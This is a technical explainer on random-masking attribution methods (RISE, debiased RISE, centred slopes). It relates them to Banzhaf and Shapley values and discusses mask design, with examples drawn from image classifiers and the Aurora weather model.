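With smooth masks, the two methods also differ in scale. Debiased RISE divides the covariance by p(1 − p), the variance of a binary mask, but smooth masks vary less. The black-sheep pixel had a mask variance of 0.125, half the binary value of 0.25, so its debiased score would be 0.32 against a slope of 0.64. RISE enlarges its masks by bilinear interpolation and shifts them at random in both directions. Away from the edges, the variance of these masks is about four ninths of p(1 − p), so the debiased scores there are about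 four ninths of the slopes.

### An example with four masks

Take a forecast that depends on just two regions, with a score in kelvin of

S = 280 + 2M₁

Keeping region 1 raises the forecast by 2 K. Region 2 has no effect. The keep probability is one half, and the four random masks happen to be the following:

| Run | M₁ | M₂ | Score (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 282 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 282 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
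| 4 | 1 | 1 | 282 |

The RISE average of region 1 is the sum of the scores in runs 1, 2 and 4, divided by N · p = 2, which gives 846 / 2 = 423. For region 2 it is 564 / 2 = 282. Debiased RISE gives 283 for region 1 and 1 for region 2. The centred slope is the average score when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden, which is 282 − 280 = 2 for region 1 and 282 − 281 = 1 for region 2.

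The next table compares these results with the same calculation in degrees Celsius, where 280 K is 6.85 °C, and with the expected values over all possible masks. Each entry gives the value for region 1, then the value for region 2.

| Estimator | Four masks, in kelvin | Four masks, in Celsius | Expected, in kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE average | 423, 282 | 13.28, 8.85 | 282, 281 |
| Debiased RISE | 283, 1 | 9.85, 1 | 2, 0 |
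| Centred slope | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The value of 423 is higher than any forecast the model made. Region 1 was visible in three runs out of four instead of the expected two, so the RISE average counts the 280 K offset one and a half times, which accounts for 420 of the 423. In debiased RISE, the same imbalance contributes 280 of the 283. Region 2 was visible in exactly half the runs, so its offset cancels in the debiased version.

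The centred slope still gives region 2 a value of 1, where the right answer is 0, because the two regions' masks are correlated by chance. Region 1 was visible in both of the runs that showed region 2, but in only one of the two that hid it, so the slope attributes half of region 1's effect to region 2. This error doesn't depend on the offset and would be the same if the forecast were 0 K or 1,000 K. More masks would reduce it. Fitting both regions together by least squares would remove it here, because only values of 2 for region 1 and 0 for region 2 fit all four runs exactly.

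### The noise from an offset of 280 K

The problem persists with a thousand masks, a more realistic number than four. Suppose the score is 280 K in every run, so no region matters, and the analyst uses 1,024 binary masks with a keep probability of one half. The noise is easiest to express as a *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, which measures how far a value typically lies from its mean.

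For the mean mask value M̄ᵢ, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p) / N) = 0.5 / 32 ≈ 0.0156

In terms of runs, a typical location is visible in 512 of them, give or take 16. A location that happens to be visible in 528 runs gets a RISE average of 280 × 528 / 512 = 288.75 K, although nothing about it is special. Multiplying the standard deviation of M̄ᵢ by the factor in each formula gives the noise from the offset alone:

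| Estimator | Offset contributes | Standard deviation (K) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE average | 280 · M̄ᵢ / p | 8.75 |
| Debiased RISE | 280 · (M̄ᵢ − p) / (p(1 − p)) | 17.5 |
| Centred slope | 0 | 0 |

At this keep probability, debiased RISE doubles both the real effects and the noise, so its ratio of effect to noise is the same as the original's, even though it looks worse.

For the North Atlantic forecast of about 260 K, the noise in the RISE average would be about 8 K, whereas smoothing the model's inputs everywhere changed the score by only 0.52 K. In another case, Koprolin and colleagues explained the geopotential at 500 hPa, a measure of the height of that pressure level. Smoothing changed it by 7.94 m²/s², from a value of more than 50,000 m²/s², while the noise from the offset would exceed 1,500 m²/s².

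The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so cutting it from 8.75 K to 0.5 K by adding masks would take 313,600 model runs. Smooth masks vary less and reduce the noise by about a third, which is not enough to matter here.

The noise also forms smooth blobs, because neighbouring locations share mask cells. A cell that was visible slightly too often produces a blob about the size of the cell. On a weather map, the blob could easily be mistaken for a region that influences the forecast.

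For image classifiers, the same calculation gives noise that is small relative to the map's range. Hatakeyama and colleagues used 8,000 masks for their traffic signs. If the offset was near the middle of each range, it added noise of about 0.005 to the map that ran from 0.375 to 0.550 and about 0.0002 to the one that ran from 0.016 to 0.023, or around 3% of the range in both cases. This may be why the original estimator worked well enough on photographs for the problem to attract little attention.

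The centred slope removes only the noise that comes from the offset. Scores still vary from run to run because other regions are masked at random. In Koprolin and colleagues' tests, maps from independent sets of 1,024 masks had an average correlation of 0.68.

### What centring changes

A sceptic could argue that all this is cosmetic. In expectation, the centred slope is

Cov(S, Mᵢ) / Var(Mᵢ) = (E[Mᵢ] / Var(Mᵢ)) · (expected RISE average at i − E[S])

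If the mask has the same mean and variance at every location, the centred estimator subtracts a constant from the RISE map and multiplies the result by a positive constant, so the ranking of locations stays the same. With enough masks, someone who only wants to know which part of a photograph matters most can use either map.

Work on linear models supports the objection. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, calculated what several attribution methods give for the last layer of a classifier. The inputs to this layer are not pixels but the strengths uⱼ of a set of visual concepts, and the output is a weighted sum plus a constant:

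S = b + Σⱼ uⱼwⱼ

When the mask values average one half, the expected score with concept i fully visible is

b + ½ · Σⱼ uⱼwⱼ + ½ · uᵢwᵢ

The first two terms are the same for every concept. The last is half of uᵢwᵢ, the concept's actual contribution to the output. *Gradient times input* also returns uᵢwᵢ, because the gradient of S with respect to uᵢ is wᵢ. On a linear layer, the two methods therefore agree up to a multiplicative and an additive constant. Fel proves that these constants don't affect tests that add or remove concepts in order of importance, because they don't change the order.

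*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), an earlier paper with the same derivation, shows that the constants don't affect a correlation test either. The test removes a fixed number of concepts at a time and correlates the drop in the score with the sum of the removed concepts' importance values. The additive constant raises every sum by the same amount, so the correlation stays at 1.

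These results concern expected values, and the ranking can fail on a particular sample of masks. In the two-region forecast, suppose the four masks had been (1,1), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,0), giving scores of 282, 280, 280 and 282. Region 2 is visible three times, and its RISE average is 421, against 282 for region 1. Debiased RISE gives 280 for region 2 and 2 for region 1. Both methods rank the irrelevant region 2 far ahead. The centred slope is 2 for region 1 and about −1.3 for region 2, so it ranks them correctly, although the value for region 2 should be 0.

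The equal-variance condition can also fail. Petsiuk and colleagues shift their masks at random horizontally and vertically, which evens out the variance. Koprolin and colleagues describe a shift in longitude only for the global weather grid. The mask's variance is then up to twice as large along a line of latitude through the centres of the mask cells as along one on the boundary between two rows. The centred slope divides by the variance at each location, so even with unlimited masks it could rank some locations differently from the RISE average.

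The zero point matters even when the ranking doesn't change. A probability is never negative, so neither is its RISE average, and a region that counts against a class only gets a somewhat lower positive value. GeoXplain normally shows positive attributions in red and negative ones in blue. It stores each map in 256 steps and scales signed maps symmetrically around zero. If it scaled a RISE average near 280 K this way, each step would cover about 2.2 K, and effects of half a degree would show as only one or two shades of red.

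The plus or minus sign of a pixel's value can also help explain a classifier's error. For their coloured masks, Hatakeyama and colleagues take the average score with a pixel painted in a given colour and subtract the average score with the pixel kept, so a positive value means that the paint raises the score. One classifier mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". The map for "priority road" was strongly positive for red paint at the centre of the road sign, which suggested that the classifier had failed to recognise it because the red was absent, possibly through overexposure.

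Hatakeyama and colleagues also read a value near zero as a sign that a pixel has almost no effect on the classification. Their proposition supports only the converse, that a pixel with no effect gets zero. A region that raises the score in some masks and lowers it in others can average out to zero.

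## What a centred score means when regions interact

The effect of one region often depends on which other regions are visible. The centred slope reduces these varying effects to one number per region. Its meaning is easiest to work out for masks made of separate regions, each fully visible or fully hidden independently of the rest. Enlarged RISE masks are smoother, and their neighbouring pixels are correlated.

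### The main effect

For binary masks, the expected centred slope is Δᵢ, the average score with region i visible minus the average score with it hidden. Write T for the set of other regions that are visible in a run, and S(T) for the score when only those regions are visible. Because the regions are independent, the runs that show region i contain the same mixture of sets T as the runs that hide it. The difference between the two averages is then an average of like-for-like comparisons:

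main effect of i = Σ_T P(T) · [S(T with i) − S(T)]

P(T) = pᵗ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵗ

Here n is the number of regions and t is the number of regions in T. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when region i joins a particular set of visible regions. The *main effect* is the average of these changes, weighted by how often each set occurs.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derived the same average by finding the linear function that best fits the score over all random masks. They showed that each region's coefficient in this function is its main effect. They also proved that a region that never lowers the score cannot get a negative value.

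A region that never changes the score has a main effect of zero, so a nonzero main effect proves that the region changes the score in at least one combination. A negative main effect proves that the region lowers the score in at least one combination. A main effect of zero rules out any influence only if the region's effects all have the same sign across combinations.

### The derivative of the expected score

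Now let each region have its own keep probability pᵢ. The expected score is

E[S] = pᵢ · E[S | Mᵢ = 1] + (1 − pᵢ) · E[S | Mᵢ = 0]

Neither conditional average depends on pᵢ, because each one fixes the state of region i. The expected score is therefore a straight line in pᵢ, and its derivative is

∂E[S] / ∂pᵢ = E[S | Mᵢ = 1] − E[S | Mᵢ = 0] = Δᵢ

So the main effect is also the rate at which the expected score changes with pᵢ, the probability that region i is visible. Raising pᵢ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds a tenth of the main effect to the expected score.

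If all regions share one keep probability p, raising it makes all of them more visible at once, and their rates add up:

dE[S] / dp = Σᵢ Δᵢ

In the three-input classifier that outputs the largest of its inputs, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)², since the output is 0 only when the first two inputs are both hidden. Its derivative with respect to p is 2(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this equals 1, the sum of the three main effects (0.5, 0.5 and 0).

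### Banzhaf and Shapley values

When p is one half, every set T has the same probability, 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the main effect is the plain average of the changes over all sets. Game theorists call this the *Banzhaf value*. It comes from a 1965 index of voting power, with regions here corresponding to voters and the score to the outcome of the vote. Covert and colleagues noted that the original RISE computes only part of the Banzhaf value, because it ignores the runs that hide the region. The centred slope includes those runs. For other keep probabilities the usual name is *weighted Banzhaf value*, although *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) uses "binomial value".

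The better-known *Shapley value* averages the same changes with different weights. It averages them over all sets T of each size, then averages the results across sizes. With three regions, the other two can be both hidden, both visible, or one hidden and one visible, which can happen in two ways. The Banzhaf value gives each of these four cases a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to both hidden, 1/3 to both visible and 1/6 to each mixed case.

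On RISE's grid of 49 cells, about 97% of the Banzhaf weight falls on sets in which 17 to 31 of the other 48 cells are visible. Only 31% of the Shapley weight falls there, and the rest is spread over sets with fewer or more visible cells. Occlusion's comparison, in which all the other cells are visible, has a weight of 1/49 in the Shapley value and about one in 281 trillion in the Banzhaf value.

The two also differ in whether they add up. Shapley values always sum to the total change, which is the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden. The derivative explains why. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, build on a 1972 result by Guillermo Owen that the Shapley value is the main effect averaged over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1:

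Shapley value of i = ∫₀¹ Δᵢ(p) dp

Summing over the regions turns the right-hand side into the integral of dE[S] / dp, which is the total change in the expected score from p = 0 to p = 1.

Banzhaf values need not sum to the total change in score. If any one of four copies of the evidence is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, each copy has a Banzhaf value of 0.125, and they sum to 0.5. If the score is 1 when at least two of three regions are visible and 0 otherwise, each region has a Banzhaf value of 0.5, and they sum to 1.5. The corresponding Shapley values are 1/4 and 1/3, which sum to 1 in both cases.

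If two regions were always shown or hidden together, the merged region's Banzhaf value would be the sum of their separate values. For two of the four copies, this is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. The rule fails for larger groups. For example, three copies merged into one have a value of 0.5, while their separate values sum to 0.375. Adding up the centred slopes over a whole animal therefore doesn't give the effect of showing or hiding the animal.

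Covert and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it divides up the whole score, but they accept that the choice may depend on the use. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often find Banzhaf values more intuitive for AI, since every set of regions counts equally. The values don't need to add up to the whole score to show which regions have the largest effects, but a statement such as "this region accounts for 30% of the score" requires the Shapley value. Both values are also linear, meaning that the values for a sum of scores are the sums of the values for each score (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025, *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*). The map for the average humidity over a box around Zurich is therefore the average of the maps for the points inside it.

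### Four cases with two regions

With only two regions, the main effect of region 1 has two ingredients. Let d₀ be the change in the score from showing region 1 while region 2 is hidden, and d₁ the change while region 2 is visible. Then

main effect of region 1 = (1 − p) · d₀ + p · d₁ = d₀ + p · (d₁ − d₀)

The difference d₁ − d₀ is the *interaction* between the regions. If it is zero, the keep probability doesn't matter. The table applies the formula to four simple models. In the first three, the score rises from 0 with both regions hidden to 1 with both visible. By symmetry, region 2 has the same main effect as region 1.

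| Model | d₀ | d₁ | Main effect | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each region adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both needed | 0 | 1 | p | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Either enough | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one needed | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2p | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

At a keep probability p of one half, the first three models produce identical maps, with 0.5 for each region, so adding more masks would not distinguish them. A second set of runs at a different p would distinguish them, because the slopes rise with p if both regions are needed, fall if either is enough, and stay the same if the effects are additive.

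In the last model, showing a region always changes the score by one point, yet both regions get zero at p = 0.5 because the change is an increase half the time and a decrease the other half.

Many photographs contain more than one set of regions that is enough on its own. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) counted such sets in 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 squares. One photograph of a goldfinch had three different regions that were each enough. In the widest search, about 18% of the photographs had two or more such sets with no square in common, and about 31% did if the sets could share one square. The exact shares are uncertain, because the paper also reports an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per photograph, while the percentages imply about 1.2.

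A region's effect can also change sign depending on what else is visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that was enough for ResNet50 to recognise a ladybug. When they uncovered a few more pixels, the answer changed to "eft", a young newt, but the model labelled the complete photograph a ladybug again. In a picture of a washbasin, one part of the image gave a confidence of about 0.76, and adding a second part lowered it to 0.6, even though the classifier also labelled the second part "washbasin" on its own. A region like that could have a positive slope when masks hide most of the image and a negative one when they hide little. A negative value would mean that keeping the region lowers the score on average, not that the region looks like something else.

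Whether regions interact can also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for a class are −2 with both regions hidden, and revealing each region adds 4. On that scale the effects are additive, and each region has a main effect of 4 at every p. As a probability, the score is 0.12 with neither region, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. The first region revealed adds 0.76 and the second only 0.12, so either region alone appears nearly enough. Covert and colleagues mention log-odds as an alternative to probabilities for such methods.

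### The keep probability as part of the question

The effect of p grows quickly with the number of regions involved. If the score is 1 only when all of k regions are visible, one of them matters only when the other k − 1 are visible, so its main effect is pᵏ⁻¹. If any one of k interchangeable regions is enough, one of them matters only when all the others are hidden, and its main effect is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For five regions:

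| Model | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five needed | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 | 0.2 |
| Any one of five enough | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

An effect of 0.0001 is almost impossible to detect. When all five regions are needed and p is 0.1, the chance that any of 4,000 masks shows them together is about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the score is 0 in every run and the map is blank, although hiding any one of the five regions would destroy the prediction.

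As p approaches 1, all other regions are visible, and the main effect approaches the value that occlusion gives. As p approaches 0, all other regions are hidden, and the main effect approaches the change in score from showing the region alone. Both limits can be zero for a region that matters. For example, if the score is 1 when at least two of three regions are visible and 0 otherwise, each region's main effect is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but approaches 0 at both extremes.

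The photographs that Shitole and colleagues describe often combine the two patterns: they contain separate groups of squares, and any one group suffices, but only when all of it is visible. With two groups of five squares, a square matters only when the other four in its group are visible and the second group is incomplete. Its main effect is therefore p⁴ · (1 − p⁵), where p is the keep probability. This is 0.06 at the usual p of one half, peaks at 0.29 when p is about 0.85, and falls to zero as p approaches 1. The peak depends on the sizes of the groups, so no single keep probability is best for every photograph.

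*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) tested three keep probabilities on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Image patches and caption words were masked together. Explanations made at p = 0.7 ranked parts of the input better when up to half of it was missing, and those made at p = 0.3 ranked them better when more than half was missing. We would expect this from the formula for the main effect, because each setting mostly samples inputs with about that share kept. Baniecki and colleagues see a reason to prefer higher values of p, because heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous, and so unlike the inputs the model normally receives.

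Their explanations also include a value for each pair of patches or words. They show that when a score has no interactions beyond pairs, a region's main effect is its own term plus p times the sum of its pair interactions, which extends the two-region formula above. They then tested whether explanations could match each object named in a caption to the right picture in a collage of four. Banzhaf values without pair terms scored 0.64 with one object and 0.35 with four, where chance is 0.25. With pair terms, the scores were 0.81 and 0.83. Part of this gap comes from the task itself, because a map with one value per patch cannot show which word the patch belongs to. Using pair terms also means estimating many more values, since a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, and the 18 by 36 grid that Koprolin and colleagues used in their tests on Aurora has 209,628.

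The adapter in the Aurora tests masks one variable at a time, which is another choice of this kind because it in effect gives the other variables a keep probability of 1. If Aurora can get the same information from humidity as from temperature, both maps could show weak effects even though the forecast depends on having at least one of them.

### From a high score to "the model uses this region"

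A reader who sees a bright region on a map will usually conclude that the model uses it. That conclusion rests on five premises.

*The measured slope is close to the expected slope.* With too few masks, a bright region may be noise. The analyst can check this by making a second map from new masks, since a chance peak is unlikely to recur in the same place.

A centred score can support the claim that an effect comes from a patch roughly the size of a mask cell and not from its neighbours, but it can't support that claim about a single pixel. A pixel that the model ignores, such as one in the grass beside the black sheep, can get credit from an important neighbour, and using more masks doesn't solve this problem.

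*Showing the region caused the score to rise.* Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Random masking supports causal claims better because the analyst hides regions at random. If each region is hidden independently of the others, the runs that show it and the runs that hide it differ systematically only in that region, as in a randomised trial. But the comparison is between the region and the baseline that replaces it. A black patch may lower the score by introducing a new shape, and the slope would then partly measure the patch's effect. That explanation becomes less likely if the region stays bright on the map with a different baseline.

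*The model responds to the original input as it does to the masked ones.* This is the weakest premise. When evidence is duplicated, a region can have a large main effect even though hiding it alone would leave the original score unchanged. Raising p brings the masked inputs closer to the original, but it also shrinks the effects of duplicates. A better check is to hide only the bright region, which takes one extra run. If the score falls, the prediction for the original input depends on that region. If it doesn't, the region may still be one of several that can each support the prediction, and hiding all the bright regions together would test that.

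Whether a model "used" a region that changes its score depends on the definition of "use". Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when everything else is hidden, and necessary if hiding that set alone changes the answer. A main effect of 0.5 guarantees neither. If the answer requires both of two regions, neither is sufficient, and if either region is enough, neither is necessary.

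A defender of the map can avoid this dispute by stating what the slope measures instead of saying "uses". For a bright region southeast of Zurich on the temperature map, the claim would be that keeping the actual temperatures there, instead of the smoothed ones, raises Aurora's humidity forecast on average over random maskings of the rest of the temperature field.

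## Building masks for images and global fields

RISE makes each mask by enlarging a coarse grid of random cells to the size of the input. This blends neighbouring cells, so RISE doesn't hide separate regions independently, and its attribution maps are blurred. The amount of blur depends on the size, shape and placement of the cells and, on a globe, on latitude.

### Why RISE doesn't hide pixels one by one

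The simplest way to build a random mask is to toss a coin for every pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, slight changes in pixel values can change a classifier's confidence a great deal, so the score might reflect the speckle instead of the missing content. Second, the number of possible masks is enormous. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and therefore 2^50,176 possible masks, a number with 15,105 digits.

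Speckle may also fail to hide any whole feature of the image. If each pixel in a 32 by 32 patch is kept or hidden by an independent coin toss, the visible share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so a sheep's head of that size is always about half visible. In the master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) suggests that a classifier could still use the entire image through such fine noise.

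The number of possible masks is not a problem in itself, since a few thousand random masks can give a usable map on a grid with 563 trillion combinations. The problem is how little each pixel contributes. Suppose that revealing the whole image raises the score by T, that n separate regions contribute equally, and that each is visible with probability one half. The effect of one region is T / n. The other regions make the score vary between runs with a standard deviation of about T / (2√n), which after N runs leaves an error of about T / √(nN) in each slope. The ratio of effect to error is therefore

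(T / n) / (T / √(nN)) = √(N / n)

With 4,000 masks, the ratio is about 9 for 49 cells and 0.28 for 50,176 separate pixels. Reaching a ratio of 9 with separate pixels would take about 4.1 million masks.

### The original recipe

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps. The image has H rows and W columns of pixels, and the grid has h rows and w columns of cells.

1. Set each cell of the grid to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.
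2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation to (h + 1) · C_H by (w + 1) · C_W pixels. C_H and C_W are the height and width of a cell, H / h and W / w, rounded down.
3. Cut out a window of H by W pixels. Its top left corner lies at a random offset between (0, 0) and (C_H, C_W).

With 7 by 7 cells on a 224-pixel image, a cell is 32 pixels wide, the enlarged mask is 256 pixels wide, and the window shifts by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

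Step 2 stretches seven cells over 256 pixels, so the cells in the finished mask are slightly larger than 32 pixels. Their centres, or *nodes*, are 36.6 pixels apart, and at each node the mask takes that cell's own value. Distances below are in units of this spacing. In the Facebook Research version, the spacing is 37 pixels, and a mirrored copy of the grid fills in the border.

If the number of cells is fixed, their size depends on the dimensions of the image. On an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a 7 by 7 grid gives cells of about 274 by 154 pixels. XAITK's *RandomGrid* instead fixes the cell size in pixels and uses enough cells to cover the image. The RISE function in DEEL's Xplique library keeps the number of cells fixed but lets the user choose different numbers of rows and columns.

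### Variance and correlation

Consider a single row of pixels between two neighbouring nodes with values a and b. A pixel that lies a fraction u of the way from the first node to the second has the mask value

M = (1 − u) · a + u · b

The values a and b are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with variance p(1 − p), so for a given u the variance of M is [(1 − u)² + u²] · p(1 − p). The random shift makes every u between 0 and 1 equally likely. The mean of M is p for every u, so the overall variance is the average of this expression over u. Since (1 − u)² and u² each average 1/3, a randomly shifted mask in one dimension has a variance of (2/3) · p(1 − p).

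A second pixel one spacing further on has the value (1 − u) · b + u · c, where c is the next node. The two pixels share only node b, so their covariance is u(1 − u) · p(1 − p), which averages (1/6) · p(1 − p) over all shifts. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 1/4. Pixels two or more spacings apart share no nodes, so their correlation is zero.

In two dimensions, each node's weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical weight, so the one-dimensional variance factors and correlations multiply. The variance is (2/3)² = 4/9 of p(1 − p), and the correlation between diagonal neighbours is (1/4)² = 1/16. The table gives the correlation between two pixels separated by a given distance in one direction only, or by the same distance in both.

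| Distance in node spacings | In pixels | One direction | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 37 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 55 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 73 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume the shift covers one full grid spacing. In the original recipe it covers only 32 of the 36.6 pixels, so a faint trace of the grid remains. Away from the border, the variance differs by up to about 10% between locations along each direction. The version in MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, leaves a stronger trace. It stretches a 10 by 10 grid to only 10 pixels more than the image, so on a 224-pixel photograph the nodes are 23.4 pixels apart but the mask can move by only 10. The variance in some places is more than twice that in others.

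### A blurred copy of the effects

The correlations determine what the map shows. Take an *additive* model, in which every pixel contributes to the score in proportion to its mask value, whatever the other pixels do:

S = S₀ + Σⱼ βⱼMⱼ

Here βⱼ is the effect of revealing pixel j. The covariance of S with the mask at pixel i is Σⱼ βⱼ · Cov(Mⱼ, Mᵢ). Dividing by the variance, which is roughly the same everywhere, turns each covariance into a correlation:

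centred slope at i = Σⱼ βⱼ · correlation(Mᵢ, Mⱼ)

The map is the true pattern of effects, blurred by the correlations in the table. If a single pixel has an effect of 0.1, the map shows 0.1 at that pixel and 0.025 one spacing to the side, forming a smooth spot about 53 pixels wide at half its peak value. Using more masks reduces the noise but doesn't make the spot narrower.

Blurring can also move a peak. If two pixels 37 pixels apart in the same row each have an effect of 0.1, the map shows 0.125 at both and 0.144 halfway between them, where nothing affects the score. The map shows separate peaks only when the two effects are at least about 49 pixels apart. Effects of opposite sign partly cancel. If one pixel raises the score by 0.1 and another, half a spacing away, lowers it by 0.1, the map shows only about 0.03 and −0.03.

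Because of blurring, the values on the map also do not sum to the total change in the score, even for an additive model. In one dimension, each node's weights add up to the node spacing, d, so the sum of all mask values is d times the sum of the node values. The covariance between this sum and the mask at any one pixel is d · p(1 − p). The variance at a pixel is (2/3) · p(1 − p), so the correlations around it add up to 1.5 · d. In two dimensions they add up to 2.25 · d², or about 3,000 pixels. Summing the map therefore counts each effect about 3,000 times, or somewhat fewer near the border, where part of the spot falls outside the image.

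Map values from different grids are therefore not directly comparable. If revealing a whole photograph raises the score by 0.9 and every pixel contributes equally, a map made with 7 by 7 cells shows about 0.054 everywhere except near the border. With 14 by 14 cells, it shows 0.012 for the same model. If only a single pixel were influential, its peak value would be the same on both grids.

Real classifiers are not additive, and their response to partial masking is not linear. At a keep probability of one half, only one pixel in eight is fully visible or fully hidden, and the rest are dimmed. When Sakowicz evenly darkened 50 ImageNet photographs to 40% of their original brightness, the correct class still ranked first for 90% of them. A mask value of 0.4 may therefore hide very little, at least when the baseline is black.

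### Grids that do not move

Without the random shift, u is fixed for each pixel. The variance of the mask value is p(1 − p) at a node, half of that midway between two nodes and a quarter midway between four. The RISE average doesn't correct for these differences, because it divides by the mean mask value, which is the same everywhere. A small influential region midway between four nodes would therefore stand out from the constant offset only a quarter as much as the same region at a node. Sakowicz made RISE maps without shifts, and the grid lines were visible even with smooth masks.

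Dividing by the local variance, as the centred slope does, gives a small isolated region the right value wherever it lies on the grid, but it distorts broad effects. If every pixel contributes equally, the covariance is the same everywhere, so the slope is four times as large midway between four nodes as at a node. A pixel there is fully visible only when all four surrounding cells are visible, so its slope includes the effects of all four. Moving the grid corrects the values for both small regions and broad effects, because each pixel is then near a node in some runs and between nodes in others.

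### Voronoi cells and superpixels

The cells don't have to be square. Sakowicz's method, VRISE, scatters points at random over the image and assigns every pixel to the nearest one, which produces irregular polygons called *Voronoi cells*. Instead of shifting the masks at random, VRISE spreads them over many different sets of points, or meshes. It softens the edges with a Gaussian blur, where RISE uses bilinear interpolation. In Sakowicz's tests, VRISE needed about 100 meshes to match the quality of RISE's shifted grid.

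Sakowicz compared the two methods on all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, using 49 cells, a keep probability of one half and 1,000 meshes. The blur matched that of RISE as closely as possible, and the numbers of masks were those of the original paper. Three tests scored the maps:

- *Deletion* blacks out pixels from the most important to the least and measures how quickly the class probability falls, so a lower score is better.
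- *Insertion* restores them to a blurred copy in the same order, so a higher score is better.
- The *pointing game* checks whether the highest value on the map lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

For ResNet50, Voronoi cells improved the deletion score from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and the insertion score from 0.6582 to 0.6659, but pointing game accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. The pattern was the same for VGG16.

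These differences are small compared with a discrepancy that Sakowicz could not explain. Petsiuk and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.7267 for RISE on ResNet50, but when Sakowicz reran it, the score was lower by nine times the gain from Voronoi cells. The shape of the cells also may not explain the whole gain, because VRISE divides each score by the share of the image that its own mask leaves visible, whereas RISE divides by the expected share.

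The blur mattered more than the polygons. Sakowicz tried 2,352 combinations of settings on two photographs and found that a weaker blur than RISE's usually improved the maps, while almost no blur made them worse. A weaker blur may help because mask values are then correlated over shorter distances. With no blur, a randomly shifted grid has hard-edged square cells, and two pixels have the same mask value whenever they fall in the same cell. Their correlation falls linearly to zero at one cell width, instead of at two with RISE's smoothing, so the map is sharper. But hard edges bring back the artificial contours that the smoothing was meant to avoid. Two photographs are a small sample, and several trends differed when Sakowicz tested 200.

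LIME uses superpixels, whose boundaries follow the edges in the photograph. If the analyst hides them independently and with hard edges, their mask values are uncorrelated. For an additive model, the centred slope of each superpixel is then its true total effect, and the slopes sum to the total change in the score. This is an advantage over smooth grids, but the superpixel result depends on a single partition of the image.

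Sakowicz uses a photograph of several goldfish to show how misleading a single partition can be. In a hand-made mesh with each fish in its own cell, one fish had the highest value. Adding a boundary through that fish lowered its value, and a different fish then had the highest. Cutting the second fish as well moved the peak back to a part of the first. Sakowicz calls this *feature slicing*. A moving grid or a series of new meshes also cuts through fish, but in a different place each time.

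The Aurora adapter also offers ViT-CX, a related method. It divides the globe into a 45 by 90 grid of squares, groups the squares that the network represents similarly, and replaces one group at a time with the smoothed field. The groups can follow weather patterns, but forming them requires access to the network's internals. Like occlusion, ViT-CX can miss duplicated evidence because everything outside the hidden group stays visible.

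Mask designers can also control how many cells each mask shows. On a grid of 16 cells with a keep probability of 1/8, about 12% of random masks hide everything, which reveals nothing about where the important regions are. Sakowicz replaced such masks and, for small grids with a low keep probability, the maps settled faster. A stricter version shows exactly the same number of cells every time. This makes the cells negatively correlated, because one cell can be visible only at the expense of another. For an additive model with n cells, the slope becomes

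centred slope of cell i = βᵢ − (average effect of the other n − 1 cells)

If each of n cells raises a forecast by 1 K, this version assigns zero to every cell, although hiding them all would lower the forecast by n kelvin.

### Large cells or small ones

Smaller cells give a sharper map, but each one has a smaller effect. Halving the width of a cell quadruples the number of cells, so the ratio of effect to error, √(N / n), halves. Restoring it takes four times as many masks. Sakowicz reports that maps from grids with fewer than six cells per side settled quickly but were coarse, while those with more than twelve were noisy unless they used over 10,000 masks.

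Interactions make small cells even less suitable. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog only when its whole face is visible. If the face covers four cells and the keep probability is one half, one mask in 16 shows all of it. If the cells are half as wide, the face covers 16 of them and only one mask in 65,536 shows it all, so a set of 4,000 masks would probably include none that do. Masks with large cells are more likely to show the whole face, but they can't reveal whether the eyes or the snout mattered.

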